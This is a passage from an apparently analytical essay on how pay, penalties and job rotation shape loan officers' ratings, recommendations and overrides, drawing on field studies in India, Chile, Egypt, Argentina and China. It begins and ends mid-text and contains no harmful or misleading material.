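Before deciding on each application, the officer rated the applicant's credit risk from 0 to 100, with higher ratings meaning lower risk. The researchers told officers that the ratings did not affect their pay and that nobody running the experiment would review them, so officers had no obvious reason to distort the ratings.

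Some officers inflated their ratings anyway. The introduction to the journal version says that volume pay inflated ratings by up to 0.3 standard deviations, the figure given in the first section, but the tables show a smaller effect. Officers on volume pay rated applicants 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations higher than officers on low-powered pay, and this difference disappears when the regression compares each officer with herself on the same files. The 0.3 figure is the effect of a Rs 100 bonus for repaid loans in the 2011 draft by Cole and colleagues. A Rs 50 version of that bonus inflated ratings by 0.16. Both bonus effects hold when the regression compares officers with themselves, though the larger one mostly disappeared in sessions where officers paid for information.

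Cole and colleagues offer three explanations for the higher ratings. An officer who looks less carefully finds fewer problems, so she gives higher ratings. She may not want a low rating on record next to a loan she is about to approve. Or she may persuade herself that the applicant is sound, because approving a loan she believes is bad is uncomfortable. Officers had been told that nobody would review the ratings, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. If the third is right, questioning officers about their ratings won't uncover the problem, because they believe what they wrote.

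Inflation matters because banks use these ratings to check their officers' work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a neutral rater would give the loans approved at a strict branch an average of 74 and those at a lax branch an average of 71. Ratings in the experiment had a standard deviation of about 16 points, so if only the lax branch inflates its ratings, by 0.3 standard deviations, it adds about 5 points and reports an average of 76. An auditor who compares averages would then send inspectors to the strict branch. Inflation of 0.16 standard deviations would add 2.5 points, enough to hide most of the difference.

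In the 2011 draft, the Rs 100 bonus raised ratings by 0.23 standard deviations for good loans and by 0.45 for loans that had defaulted or that the lender had refused. This narrowed the gap between the ratings of good and bad borrowers, making the ratings less useful for ranking them.

The danger that inflated ratings pose for overrides depends on where the rating enters the process. At the US bank, the officer's rating fed into the computer's guidelines, so an inflated rating would improve the computer's recommendation, and the officer could approve a weak applicant without an override on record.

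The experiment suggests a better way to audit. More than 100 officers rated each file, so Cole and colleagues could judge the loans that one group approved by the ratings that other officers gave under low-powered pay. A bank could do the same with a sample of its loans. This method also showed that officers on high-powered pay avoided files on which their colleagues disagreed. That is a sensible response to a penalty, but the bank could lose some good loans in the cases where judgement is most useful.

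### What the lab left out

The officers never met a borrower. This was realistic for such loans, because at lenders of this kind sales agents collect the information and loan officers decide from the file. But it meant the officers lacked the interviews and local knowledge that usually justify an override. They also could not keep a promising applicant to themselves, as some officers did in an experiment in Chile.

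The officers' careers weren't at stake either, so pay may have affected them more in the experiment than it would at work, where a bad loan can keep an officer from being promoted. Cole and colleagues still found some signs of career concerns. Officers from private banks, where promotion probably depends more on performance, read more of each file, and older officers, who had less of their careers ahead of them, read less. But the 2011 draft reported that older and more experienced officers made more effort, so the evidence on age is unreliable.

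The experiment also doesn't show which part of the high-powered pay package made it effective. High-powered pay had a bigger bonus and a bigger penalty than low-powered pay, and no payment for refusals.

### A bank that rewarded volume and penalised bad loans

Outside the lab, officers can respond to a penalty in ways other than reading files more carefully. Behr, Drexler and colleagues (2020), in *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior*, studied a large international commercial bank that rewarded its officers for lending volume and cut their bonus when their loans performed poorly. A 2014 version of the paper covers more than 45,000 loans by 240 officers at a large European commercial bank. The study measured how officers divided their time between finding borrowers, screening applications and monitoring existing loans, but it did not measure overrides.

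Officers who were at risk of losing their bonus looked for more new customers and monitored existing borrowers more closely, especially towards the end of the month, when the payment was near. In the Indian experiment, too, officers worked harder when they stood to lose money, and the money had more effect when it was due soon, as the monthly bonus also did in the US pilot. In another draft, Behr and colleagues report that officers who had lost their bonus in the previous period didn't work harder in the next one.

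The two studies differ on screening, the task that matters most for overrides. In India, high-powered pay made officers read more of each file, but reviewing files was their only task. At the bank Behr and colleagues studied, the evidence for better screening is weak. One draft found no increase in screening effort, and the 2017 version found one only "in some specifications". The published abstract mentions only prospecting and monitoring.

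The Indian officers became slightly stricter about approvals when they faced a penalty. By contrast, Behr and colleagues found in the 2014 version of their paper that officers whose portfolios were deteriorating approved a higher share of applications, and that the resulting loans were better than average. These officers may have gone after safer customers, so fewer applicants needed refusing. In that version they also made fewer new loans, but in later versions they looked for more, so the effect on lending volume is uncertain.

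An officer with a failing portfolio can protect her bonus by chasing late payments, which may be quicker and more reliable than judging new applicants more carefully. If the bank measures the share of her loans that are overdue, she can also lower it by adding good new loans. Both help the bank without improving her judgement of applicants. In the 2014 version, officers also neglected work that benefited the bank but that their contract did not directly reward.

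## Loan officers in Chile who held back good borrowers

At one of Chile's largest microlenders, loan officers were supposed to tell the lender which of their borrowers deserved a bigger loan, but they lost money when they did. Rigol and Roth (2023, *Loan Officers Impede Graduation from Microcredit*) changed the officers' pay to find out what information they had been withholding.

The experiment measured whether these officers passed on a favourable opinion of a borrower. They had no score or AI model to override, but many low-side overrides depend on the same step, because an officer who knows something good about a borrower with a poor score helps the lender only if she reports it.

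### What a good borrower was worth to her officer

Most of the lender's roughly 120,000 borrowers belong to groups of about 22 neighbours who are liable for each other's loans. If one member defaults, nobody in the group can borrow again. The loans average $860, last about four months and rarely default. Borrowers who outgrow them can "graduate" to an individual loan, which averages $3,625 and lasts about 17 months. At the time of the study, different officers under different managers handled the two kinds of loan.

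A group-loan officer earned an average monthly bonus of $330, about a quarter of her pay. The bonus depended on how many borrowers she had, how much they owed and how much of the debt was late, and it fell sharply at certain thresholds. She got no bonus if borrowers at least a week late owed more than 3% of her portfolio, averaged over three months. An officer who had ever managed 351 borrowers also lost the whole bonus if she fell below 351, unless her four-month average was still that high. The average officer had 337 borrowers, and one with 340 who had never reached 351 could still earn a bonus.

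When a borrower graduated, her officer lost her as a client, just as if she had gone to a competitor. Losing a reliable borrower was worse for the officer because it raised the share of late debt in the remaining portfolio. If the borrower's group fell below 18 members, the officer also had to find replacements by the next loan cycle.

In the model from the first section, an officer lost nothing by staying silent but was worse off if she recommended a borrower, whether or not the borrower repaid. Even the safest borrower was therefore not worth recommending. Before the study, the lender received almost no recommendations from these officers.

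### Asking before and after a pay change

The lender had to change everyone's pay at once, so Rigol and Roth randomised when they asked officers for recommendations. The study covered 243 officers and 81,220 borrowers. In November 2018 every officer got a list of her borrowers and marked the ones she would endorse for a larger loan. About three months later, a random half of the officers updated their lists. Five days after that, the lender announced an unexpected new pay rule, and two days later all officers updated their lists.

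Under the new rule, a borrower who graduated still counted towards her old officer's bonus for six months, and the officer got an extra loan cycle to refill a small group. This was worth about $6 per graduate, or 0.5% of an officer's monthly pay. A month later the lender added a points scheme. An officer gained three points if a borrower she had endorsed graduated and repaid well, and lost one if the borrower repaid badly. Three points could be exchanged for a day off, and one for a sleeping bag or a pair of headphones.

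The points were generous enough that, counting them alone, an officer would gain on average by endorsing anyone with less than a 75% chance of repaying badly, since the cut-off formula gives 3/(3 + 1). Rigol and Roth wanted to see whether officers had been holding back good borrowers, and didn't claim that either scheme was the best way to pay officers.

In November the officers endorsed about 20 borrowers each, some 4,700 in all. The half who updated their lists three months later added almost nobody. Officers who answered just after the grace period began named 1.1 to 1.6 more borrowers each than officers on the old pay, and the difference rose to between 2.1 and 2.4 after the points scheme began. Together the two changes added about 500 names, an increase of 11%.

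A week is too short for an officer to learn much about her borrowers, so she must already have known about the people she added. It is less clear that she added them for the money. Rigol and Roth acknowledge that officers may have taken the new rule as a sign that managers wanted more graduates, which seems plausible to me with only $6 at stake. Asking officers for recommendations also had a much larger effect than changing their pay. When the lender handed them a list, with the old bonus still in force, recommendations rose from almost none to 4,700.

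### Whom the officers had held back

Rigol and Roth go further and argue that officers had been withholding their best borrowers. The borrowers whom officers added later were about two years younger after the first change and had slightly smaller loans. Their records were otherwise similar to those of earlier borrowers, so if they were better, it was in ways that only the officer knew about.

The group loans give the broadest evidence, because Rigol and Roth could follow every borrower whether or not she graduated. About 2.6% of the borrowers whom nobody endorsed defaulted at some point in the study, compared with 1.7% of those whom officers endorsed under the old pay and 1.0% of those they endorsed only after the pay changed. This last group were the clients an officer would most want to keep. The difference between the two endorsed groups is of borderline statistical significance, but it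 becomes clearer after adjusting for borrowers' characteristics.

The larger loans show a stronger effect, but in far fewer borrowers. According to Rigol and Roth, graduates whom officers endorsed after the pay changes defaulted less than half as often as those they endorsed before. The averages in their tables are consistent only if this later group had 24 people, 14 from the grace-period survey and 10 from the points survey. The lender didn't see the endorsements during the study, so only a few of the 500 happened to graduate.

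None of the 24 endorsed graduates had defaulted by February 2020, compared with 2.4% of graduates whom nobody had endorsed. That isn't very informative, since a group of 24 unendorsed graduates would also have had no defaults more than half the time. Defaults rose during the pandemic. By late 2022, 36% of the unendorsed graduates had defaulted, but none of the 14 endorsed in the grace-period survey had. Chance alone would produce that about once in 500 times. Four of the 10 endorsed in the points survey had defaulted, which is no better than the rate for unendorsed graduates. Generous points may have led officers to name weaker borrowers, but 10 borrowers are too few to tell.

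After graduating, borrowers from the later surveys also increased their monthly business profits by about $1,300 more than graduates whom nobody had endorsed, while borrowers endorsed under the old pay showed no such advantage. But this comparison covers only 108 people, including those without an endorsement, and only borrowers who applied for another loan after 2020, so it leaves out businesses that had failed by then. An earlier version of the study, *Loan Officers Impede Graduation from Microfinance* (Rigol and Roth, 2021), estimated that graduates from the later surveys were 34% more profitable for the lender. I would treat that figure with the same caution.

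Rigol and Roth also tested whether officers held back good borrowers to protect their pay, using a method that doesn't depend on which borrowers graduated. Losing one borrower usually left an officer's bonus unchanged, but it could bring her closer to a threshold below which the bonus would fall. They therefore estimated each borrower's contribution to the bonus by adding the officer's borrowers one at a time in many random orders and averaging the change in the bonus when that borrower joined. They then used officers' distance from the thresholds to separate the cost of losing a borrower from the borrower's own merits.

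Under the old pay, a borrower who was one standard deviation more costly to lose was about 1 percentage point less likely to get an endorsement, compared with an average chance of 5.9%. This is good evidence that the bonus mattered. Rigol and Roth report that the effect shrank to 0.2 points or less after the pay changes. But officers added endorsements for only about 0.4% of borrowers after the first change and 0.2% after the second, so the effect was no smaller relative to those rates. The effect did disappear after the changes on a cruder measure that counts only the bonus an officer would lose immediately.

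### An error that never becomes a default

When an officer keeps a good borrower on small loans, the borrower keeps repaying and the officer's default rate stays low. The lender loses the interest on a larger loan, and the borrower may lose the chance to expand. Because neither loss appears in the default figures, the officer may even look like one of the lender's best.

The same thing can happen when a lender uses a credit score. Suppose an officer overrides the score to approve 30 borrowers she knows well, and two of them default. If the bank earns 8 on each repaid loan and loses 60 on each default, as in the first section, her overrides earned it 104. A colleague who knew 30 similar borrowers but followed the score and refused them earned the bank nothing, yet she has the better default record. Because she made no overrides, a review of overrides wouldn't find her mistake either.

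Penalties for default improved the Indian officers' decisions on bad loans, but such penalties also give officers a reason to keep quiet about good borrowers whose prospects are uncertain. Fear of an investigation can have the same effect. Officers in Chile had another reason to keep quiet, because they lost the borrower even if the larger loan went well.

Many microlenders pay officers in a similar way. Rigol and Roth surveyed 46 of them, mostly in Latin America and India, and found that 31 offered larger loans to graduates. Of those, 15 used separate officers for the two kinds of loan, paid them for the size or quality of their portfolios and gave them no bonus when a borrower graduated. The researchers reached these lenders through personal contacts and Harvard's research centres, so the proportion may differ among other lenders.

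After the study, the Chilean lender put one manager at each branch in charge of both kinds of loan, so the same person gains when a good borrower graduates and loses when a bad one does. Rigol and Roth give no figures on how well this worked.

### How a lender could find the missing names

A lender that plans to change its officers' pay can copy the Chilean design. It asks a random half of its officers to recommend borrowers the week before the announcement and the other half the week after. It then lends to borrowers from both lists and compares how they repay. The design doesn't require paying some officers less than others.

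Counting names is not enough, because officers rewarded for each recommendation will recommend more people whether or not they are good borrowers. The comparison also needs far more than 24 loans, since a lender would need about 430 borrowers from each list to reliably tell a 5% default rate from a 10% one.

Lenders whose bonus rules have steep drops can check, without changing anyone's pay, whether officers are holding back recommendations. If officers just above a threshold recommend fewer borrowers than officers well above it, and their borrowers are otherwise similar, the bonus is probably the reason.

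In Chile, graduates whom officers had endorsed under the old pay scheme repaid their larger loans no better than graduates whom nobody had endorsed. Later surveys suggest that at least some officers knew more than they had said, but a lender that saw only the repayment results might decide that its officers had poor judgement and stop asking them.

### Penalising wrong refusals in Egypt

A lender could also penalise officers for turning down good borrowers, but it usually can't tell which rejected applicants would have repaid. *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?* (Jung, 2025) avoided this problem by using 50 old applications that a lender had approved, so the outcome of each loan was known. The participants were 720 loan officers from 29 Egyptian microlenders.

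Each officer judged ten applications, six from borrowers who had repaid and four from borrowers who had defaulted. Officers earned 10 Egyptian pounds for approving a good loan and 15 for refusing a bad one, and lost the same amount if they made the wrong decision. Jung doubled these amounts for 180 randomly chosen officers. Including a fixed payment of 400 pounds, they could take home between 160 and 640 pounds, compared with 280 to 520 at the ordinary rates. Officers usually earned around 6,000 pounds a month.

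With these payments, an officer does best to approve anyone whose default risk is below 40%. Doubling the payments leaves that cut-off unchanged but makes mistakes more expensive, which gives her more reason to read carefully and less reason to act on a prejudice.

Jung tested for prejudice by randomly assigning each application a man's or a woman's name. Officers on ordinary pay approved the same application 4.4 percentage points more often when it had a man's name. The gap was 9.7 points for loans that had defaulted and about 1 point for loans that had been good, so the officers were lenient towards weak male applicants and not especially harsh towards strong female ones. Doubling the pay reduced the overall gap by 6.6 points, enough to remove it.

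Officers on doubled pay spent about seven seconds (11%) longer on each file. Their accuracy rose by 3.6 points on applications with men's names and fell by 2.1 points on those with women's names, so it hardly changed overall. Other officers got feedback on a test of their unconscious bias instead of higher pay, and their gender gap shrank by 3.9 points. That drop could be due to chance, but so could the difference between the effects of feedback and higher pay, so it isn't clear that higher pay worked better.

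The officers then judged ten more applications, and 480 of the officers saw a chatbot's recommendation first. This group could make true overrides of an AI recommendation, although Jung had fixed the recommendations in advance so that 80% were right. They made the right decision 62% to 64% of the time, compared with 55% for officers without the chatbot. They would have done better by always following the chatbot, so their overrides did more harm than good. Scepticism would have been more useful with a real model, since GPT-4o got only 48% of these loans right when Jung tested it.

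Half of these officers could also question the chatbot. When it wrongly recommended approval, they followed it about 9 percentage points more often for men than for women, while officers who could only read its advice showed no clear difference. Jung's comparisons in this round combine officers on ordinary and doubled pay, so they don't show whether doubling pay improved overrides.

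## Rotating loan officers in Argentina and India

The loan officers in Chile kept quiet about their best borrowers. Officers also have a reason to keep quiet about their worst borrowers, because a borrower in trouble suggests that the officer lent too much or noticed too late. Some lenders deal with this by rotating officers, moving each borrower to a new one after a set time. The new officer had no part in the original loan, so she has little reason to hide its problems, and the old officer knows this.

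But as a handover approaches, an officer may take less care over loans that will fall due after someone else takes over. Economists have studied this at two banks with almost the same three-year rotation rule. In Argentina, officers' reports on their borrowers became more accurate as the handover approached, but in India, the loans that officers made became worse.

Neither study measured overrides. The Argentine officers rated firms alongside a computed rating, and the researchers tracked how well the officers' own ratings predicted default. The Indian officers lent to farmers on their own judgement. The studies are still relevant because rotation affects both the information behind an override and how honestly the officer reports it.

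### A three-year limit in Argentina

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied the small and medium business division of a large multinational bank in Argentina. They followed 1,248 firms and 100 loan officers from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. The median firm owed this bank about $200,000 and borrowed from seven banks in all.

Each firm had one officer, who recommended how much to lend and gave the firm an internal rating every month. She chose among ratings of 1, 2 and 3, with 1 meaning the lowest risk. Ratings of 4 and 5 were for firms already in default or foreclosure. She used the firm's accounts and what she learned from visiting the firm and talking to its managers. The bank's computer produced a separate rating from accounts, repayment history and collateral, without using the officer's opinion.

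The bank's credit policy recommended that no officer manage the same firm for more than three years. Half of the relationships between officers and firms ended within 18 months, and the bank often passed a firm in default to a specialist. But of the relationships that reached month 34, 58% ended in the next three months, whereas fewer than 5% had ended in any month of the first two and a half years. An officer could therefore expect the three-year handover from the day she took on a firm, and its date did not depend on how the firm was doing.

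Officers earned a fixed wage and a discretionary year-end bonus that tended to rise with the revenue the bank earned from their firms. Their contracts did not reward accurate ratings, so an officer's main reason to rate firms honestly or dishonestly was her reputation.

### Why a successor makes an officer more honest

When a loan officer reports that a borrower is in trouble, the bank learns both that she can spot trouble and that a loan she arranged has gone wrong. In Hertzberg and colleagues' model, she hides the bad news if reporting it would hurt her reputation more than help it.

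In a simplified version with invented figures, half of a bank's officers are good and half are poor. Good officers make sound loans 80% of the time and poor officers 20%. When a loan is in trouble, a good officer notices 75% of the time and a poor one 25%.

Suppose a bank has 100 good loan officers and 100 poor ones, each with one loan. The good officers have 20 troubled loans and notice 15 of them. The poor officers have 80 and notice 20. Only 15 of the 35 officers who notice trouble are good, so reporting it lowers the bank's estimate that an officer is good from 50% to 43%. Staying silent leaves the estimate at 50% or slightly higher, so officers don't report the trouble they notice.

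Now suppose a successor takes over each loan. She has an even chance of noticing trouble, and she reports whatever she finds because the loan wasn't hers. If the old officer hid the trouble and the successor reports it, the bank assumes that the old officer missed it. Five good officers and 60 poor ones miss trouble, so the bank's estimate of the chance that the old officer is good drops to 8%. If the successor misses the trouble, the estimate is 62%. The estimate therefore averages 35% if the old officer hides the trouble and is 43% if she reports it, so she reports it.

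In the full model, borrowers can also recover, which gives an officer a reason to wait. At this bank, 44% of the firms with a rating of 3 had not defaulted two years later. An officer in the middle of a relationship might never have to report the trouble. As the handover gets closer, the firm has less time to recover before someone else looks at it. The model therefore predicts that ratings will become less honest in the middle of a relationship and more honest towards the end.

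### How the ratings changed

The researchers had to separate changes in an officer's honesty from changes in the firm's health. They used Argentina's public credit registry, which records every lender's monthly rating of each borrower, to measure how well the officer's rating predicted default over the next 12 months, beyond what the ratings from the firm's other banks predicted. This comparison helps because the other banks' ratings would also worsen if the firm was visibly deteriorating.

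At the end of the first year, firms that the officer had rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default than firms she had rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year there was no difference, so the bank could learn nothing from her choice between 1 and 2 that wasn't already in the registry. Her ratings began to predict default again around month 28, and by months 34 to 36 the gap was 28 percentage points.

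Officers had also become too optimistic. Compared with other banks' ratings, their average rating improved by about 0.12 standard deviations between the end of the first year and months 19 to 21. Over the following year it worsened by about the same amount, as officers downgraded firms that were likely to default.

If firms had become easier to judge in the third year, the computed rating should have become more accurate too, but it didn't. Officers also had to collect accounts and other documents every month to produce that rating, so they evidently hadn't stopped working in the second year. Hertzberg and colleagues conclude that officers knew the bad news and left it out. This is likely, though an officer could have kept collecting documents while asking fewer awkward questions on her visits.

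Of the firms that reached month 34 with the same officer, 42% kept that officer for at least another three months. Their ratings followed the same pattern before the expected handover, so the threat of a successor was enough to produce it. The results also held after allowing for each officer's workload in each month, and other banks' ratings of the same firms didn't change as the three-year mark approached.

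The gap of 28 points may be larger than a bank would see in calmer times, even though the researchers' controls remove a general rise in defaults within each industry. The firms began borrowing in 1997, so no officer had managed one for three years until about the end of 2000. All the evidence from around the handover therefore comes from roughly 300 relationships in the year before Argentina's financial collapse, and the researchers counted defaults into 2002.

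### What silence cost an officer

Hertzberg and colleagues had no data on officers' pay, so they measured an officer's standing by how many firms the bank gave her to manage and how much those firms owed. An officer who downgraded a firm in the six months before a likely handover later managed about 15% fewer firms, which helps explain why officers avoided such downgrades.

An officer was hurt more when she stayed silent and her successor then downgraded the firm than when she downgraded it herself. The draft's introduction puts the damage at two to four times as great, but a later section puts it at four to five times. The difference seems to come from the control variables. With the fuller set of controls, exposure by a successor reduced the number of firms an officer managed by 2.3 times as much as self-reporting did, and the amount those firms owed by 3.7 times as much. Without those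 controls, the ratios were 4.5 and 4.1. All of these figures are rough because successors rarely exposed anyone.

A new officer who downgraded a firm in her first six months was not harmed by doing so, as the model assumes. New officers seldom had to, because downgrades were ten times as common in the six months before a likely handover as in the six months after.

The quarter of officers older than 38 didn't change their ratings as a handover approached, and bad news didn't clearly hurt their careers. Rotation seems to have worked on officers who were still building their reputations.

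The bank also acted on the better information. In the year before a likely handover, a typical downgrade reduced its lending to the firm by 5% to 9%, whereas earlier rating changes had no clear effect. Total lending to firms approaching a handover also rose relative to their borrowing elsewhere. The increase was about 51% between five and two quarters before the handover. The draft gives it as 41%, but that estimate is in logarithms. Hertzberg and colleagues think the bank lent more because it could now tell sound firms from risky ones. They did not estimate whether it earned more as a result.

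The figures above come from the 2008 draft and may have changed before publication. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) published the study under the same title, and in the abstract they report more accurate ratings, more bad news and lending that responds more to officers' reports. They also confirm the draft's finding that bad news does less harm to an officer's career when she reports it herself, but the abstract doesn't include the size of the difference.

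### Crop loans at an Indian bank

*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studies a public-sector bank in India that moved its loan officers to another branch after about three years. The paper uses records of 43,771 crop loans made by 44 officers at 14 randomly chosen rural branches between 2005 and 2012.

Each branch had one loan officer, the branch manager, who met every borrower and could approve these loans without asking anyone. The median loan was 30,000 rupees (about $450), and the farmer had to repay all of it with interest after 12 months. The borrowers farmed less than two hectares and had no accounts, tax returns or public credit history. Another officer could look up only one useful fact about a farmer, whether he or she had repaid the bank before.

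Farmers failed to repay 63% of the loans in full by the due date, and 27% stayed unpaid long enough for the bank to class them as non-performing. The bank could rarely seize a farmer's land, so officers relied on local contacts and the prospect of another loan to get farmers to repay.

In practice, the bank moved officers on schedule after 33 to 39 months. A 12-month loan made in month 10 would fall due while the officer was still there, but one made after month 27 would almost certainly fall due under her successor. The default rate began to rise in month 27 and kept rising until she left.

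Bhowal and colleagues compared each officer's last loans with her earlier ones, assuming that she expected to leave after exactly 36 months. The results were:

| Loans made in the officer's | Increase in default rate | Increase when comparing loans to the same farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Last six months | 10 points | 11 points |
| Last three months | 18 points | 14 points |
| Last month | 22 points | 32 points |

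The paper describes these increases as percentages, but they are percentage points, on top of an average default rate of 63%. The regressions adjust for the general improvement in officers' loans with time in the branch, and Bhowal and colleagues report that their results hold without this adjustment.

Loans that actually passed from one officer to another did even worse, with a default rate 42 to 48 percentage points higher than that of other loans. This gap may overstate the problem, because overdue loans stay on the books longer, so loans that were going to default anyway may have been more likely to pass to a successor. The estimates in the table avoid this bias because they use the officer's expected departure date.

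### Two officers and one bad loan

When a new loan officer takes over before a crop loan is due, repayment depends on both the outgoing officer, who chose the borrower, and the incoming one, who has to monitor the farm and press for repayment. If the farmer doesn't pay, the outgoing officer can blame her successor for not chasing the loan, and the successor can say the farmer was a bad choice. The bank can't tell who is right, because neither officer's work leaves much evidence.

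In the first section's model, a perfect check on a borrower with a 10% default risk was worth 12 to an officer on a bonus and penalty. If the bank can't decide whom to blame and penalises her only half the time, the check is worth 6. If avoiding an afternoon of phone calls is worth 8 to her, she will make the calls for a loan that falls due while she is still in the branch, but not for one that falls due after she leaves. Her successor also has only half the usual incentive to chase the loan.

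The evidence that outgoing officers took less care is stronger than the evidence that their successors neglected the loans they inherited. Bhowal and colleagues point out that loans made in month 36 defaulted more often than loans made in month 33, though both were almost certain to pass to a successor. They suspect that successors neglected these loans, because successors managed the month-36 loans for longer, but they call this only suggestive. Outgoing officers may instead have taken less care in their final weeks.

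### Other reasons the last loans might fail

Evergreening, which means lending a borrower new money to repay an old loan so that no default appears, does not seem to fully explain the increase in defaults. If an officer did this until she left and her successor refused to continue, her last loans would default even if she had screened them carefully. But the last loans also defaulted more often among farmers who had borrowed from the outgoing officer only once, for whom she had no earlier loan of her own to hide.

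Another possibility is that the farmers repaid out of loyalty to an officer they knew. Drexler and Schoar's earlier research on loan officer turnover had linked loan performance to the relationship between officer and borrower, which rotation ends. If this explained the Indian results, defaults should have risen only among farmers who had borrowed from the same officer before. But defaults also rose among other repeat borrowers, and the difference between the two groups changed direction from one comparison to another. Lost relationships may explain part of the increase, but they can't explain all of it.

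Loans that outgoing officers made in the last few weeks before a handover defaulted 35 to 43 percentage points more often than loans their successors made in the first few weeks after it. New officers do take time to learn about an area, but if that were the problem, their first loans should have defaulted more often.

The most informative test uses delays in rotation. The bank sometimes kept an officer past three years because her replacement wasn't ready, so she was still there when loans she had expected to hand over fell due. The default rate on these loans was about 15 percentage points higher than on loans she had always expected to collect herself. Because the same officer made and collected them, the difference can't be due to an unfamiliar officer, a lost relationship or an end to evergreening. She probably took less care when she made them.

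The 15-point estimate, however, depends on the assumption that an officer's default rate falls by 1.9 points with every month in the branch. It measures how much worse these loans did than that trend predicts. If officers learned quickly at first and more slowly later, the late loans would look worse than they were.

Bhowal and colleagues also looked at officers whom the bank moved early, who probably had less time to plan for the move. Among loans that passed from one officer to another, the default rate was at least 17 percentage points higher when the first officer left on schedule than when they left early. That fits the idea that officers planned to take less care, but the researchers didn't know why the bank moved some officers early, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

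### The one fact a successor could look up

Among repeat borrowers, outgoing officers' last loans did go less often to farmers who had defaulted on their previous loan. The past default rate was 11.4% lower for loans that spanned a handover than for other loans, although the difference was small in most of the regressions. A successor could easily find a past default in the bank's records and report it to her superiors, but she couldn't find out whether the outgoing officer had asked about the farmer's water supply or family debts.

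The last loans therefore looked slightly better on paper than earlier ones but defaulted more often. Loans in the US pilot also got worse without looking worse on paper, though in India the officers' pay hadn't changed and they only knew that they were leaving.

New officers seem to have distrusted the loans they took over. Farmers whose loans spanned a change of officer waited 33 to 40 days longer for their next loan after repaying, and were 4 to 15 percentage points less likely to get one within six months. (These figures come from the paper's tables; its text gives 38 to 39 days and 12 to 17 points.) Some good farmers probably had to wait because the bank no longer trusted the judgement of the officer who had chosen them.

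### Why rotation worked at one bank and not the other

Bhowal and colleagues attribute the difference to what a successor can verify. The Argentine firms had accounts and paid interest during the loan, and other banks rated them every month. A successor who found a problem could document it, and the previous officer's dated ratings were on file. In India, a successor who took over an unpaid loan had no way to show what the farmer's situation had been a year earlier.

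The studies also measured different things. The researchers in Argentina looked at how honestly officers reported on firms that already owed the bank money, while those in India looked at how carefully officers made new loans. The same officer could downgrade her old borrowers honestly in her last six months while approving new ones carelessly. The Argentine firms' default rate didn't change as a handover approached, so there is no sign of carelessness there, but Hertzberg and colleagues didn't examine new loans separately.

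Officers at the Argentine bank also had more to lose. The bank gave fewer firms to officers with bad records, and all but one of the officers were still working there at the end of 2004, so what a successor discovered could still hurt them. At the Indian bank, promotion depended mainly on years of service, and the annual appraisal counted a loan's performance only when the bank could attribute it to one officer.

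Comparing two banks isn't enough to separate the effect of career incentives from the effect of a successor checking an officer's work. The best evidence that checking matters comes from within the Indian bank, where the same officers, under the same promotion rules, avoided past defaulters and took less care over everything a successor couldn't check. But checking only helps if the officer cares what her employer thinks of her. Kecht and Schneider (2026), in *Bankers' Outside Options and Financial Risk*, found that a one-standard-deviation improvement in bankers' job prospects elsewhere raised the growth rate of their banks' lending to borrowers below investment grade by 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points. An officer who can easily find another job may not worry much about what her successor will discover.

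Even where rotation works, it has drawbacks that neither study fully measured. Hertzberg and colleagues note that a new officer may not learn everything the old one knew, and that an officer who expects to hand over a firm has less reason to get to know it. In their model, the bank does best by rotating officers as often as possible, but only because the model leaves out these drawbacks.

Evidence on staff turnover gives some idea of the harm rotation can do. Using Brazilian data from 2003 to 2019, Norden et al. (2022) found in *Labor turnover and bank risk* that banks with higher turnover held smaller reserves against bad loans and grew their lending faster, but were less profitable. They attribute this to a loss of institutional memory and soft information. Rotation should do less damage, since the previous officer still works for the bank and can answer her successor's questions.

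### Overrides shortly before a handover

These results suggest that the reason an officer gives for an override matters more when she is about to leave. Suppose the officer who handles the printing shop approves a loan despite a failing score because the shop has replaced its broken machine. Her successor can visit the shop and check. If she writes instead that the owner is honest and hard-working, her successor can't tell whether she interviewed him for two hours or not at all. Neither study tested this, but a low-side override for a reason that nobody can check, made a few months before a handover, looks like the riskiest kind.

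A lender can reduce the problem by having officers record specific observations when they make the decision, as officers at the Chinese lender do in their comments. A successor can check a note such as "Saw the new machine running on 3 March." Some of what an officer knows can't be recorded this way, and an officer who has to justify every override with facts may stop using judgement she can't document.

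Lenders can also change how they rotate officers. The Argentine officers became more honest whether or not the bank moved them, so Hertzberg and colleagues suggest choosing at random which borrowers to reassign. That would keep the threat and avoid many of the moves. A random date would also make it harder for an officer to know which of her loans will fall due under someone else. But randomizing wouldn't fix the problem of shared blame. Even when the Indian bank moved officers early, the default rate on loans that spanned the handover was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than on the same group's other loans, although overdue loans may again account for part of that.

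To deal with shared blame, the lender could hold the outgoing officer responsible for the loans she approved until they fall due, wherever she is working by then. It could judge her successor on tasks that leave a record, such as visiting each borrower before the harvest. The penalty would have to be modest because the outgoing officer would sometimes be punished for her successor's mistakes, but she would no longer have a reason to screen her last loans less carefully than the rest.

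A lender that already records overrides can check whether they get worse as officers near rotation. In an invented example, low-side overrides usually default 7% of the time, but 12% when officers make them in their last six months with a borrower. Loans that follow the score default 4% of the time, or 5% in the last six months. The default rate rises five percentage points for overrides and one point for other loans, so about four points of the increase are specific to overrides. The lender should count the six months back from the date each officer expected to leave. If it uses the actual date, officers it moved early because their loans were failing will distort the comparison.

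## Personal liability for bad loans in China and India

At the rural Indian bank, outgoing officers took less care partly because nobody could tell whether they or their successors were responsible when a crop loan failed. A lender can remove that doubt by making one named person responsible for each judgement. A large Chinese bank did this in 2002 and 2003, and its officers' ratings became much better at predicting which firms would repay. In India, officers of public banks faced anti-corruption investigations over failed loans, and branches lent less after a fraud was discovered.

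The Chinese study measured how accurate officers' own ratings were, and the Indian studies mainly measured how much branches lent. The officers in these studies were not overruling a credit score or an AI model.

### Signed ratings at a Chinese bank

Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) studied a state-owned bank with branches across China in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*. The bank's loan officers gave each firm an internal rating from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest). The officers looked at the firm's profits and repayment record and talked to its executives, its customers and local officials.

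Before the reform, a group of officers produced the rating and branch executives signed the report. Under rules announced in April 2002, the officer who made the rating signed it, and the bank could hold her liable for a bad loan that relied on an inaccurate one. Qian and colleagues compared 3,665 loans from before the reform with 33,996 from 2004 to 2006, leaving out the period when the bank was introducing the rules. These are the shares of loans that firms repaid in full and on time:

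| Officer's rating | Before the reform | After the reform |
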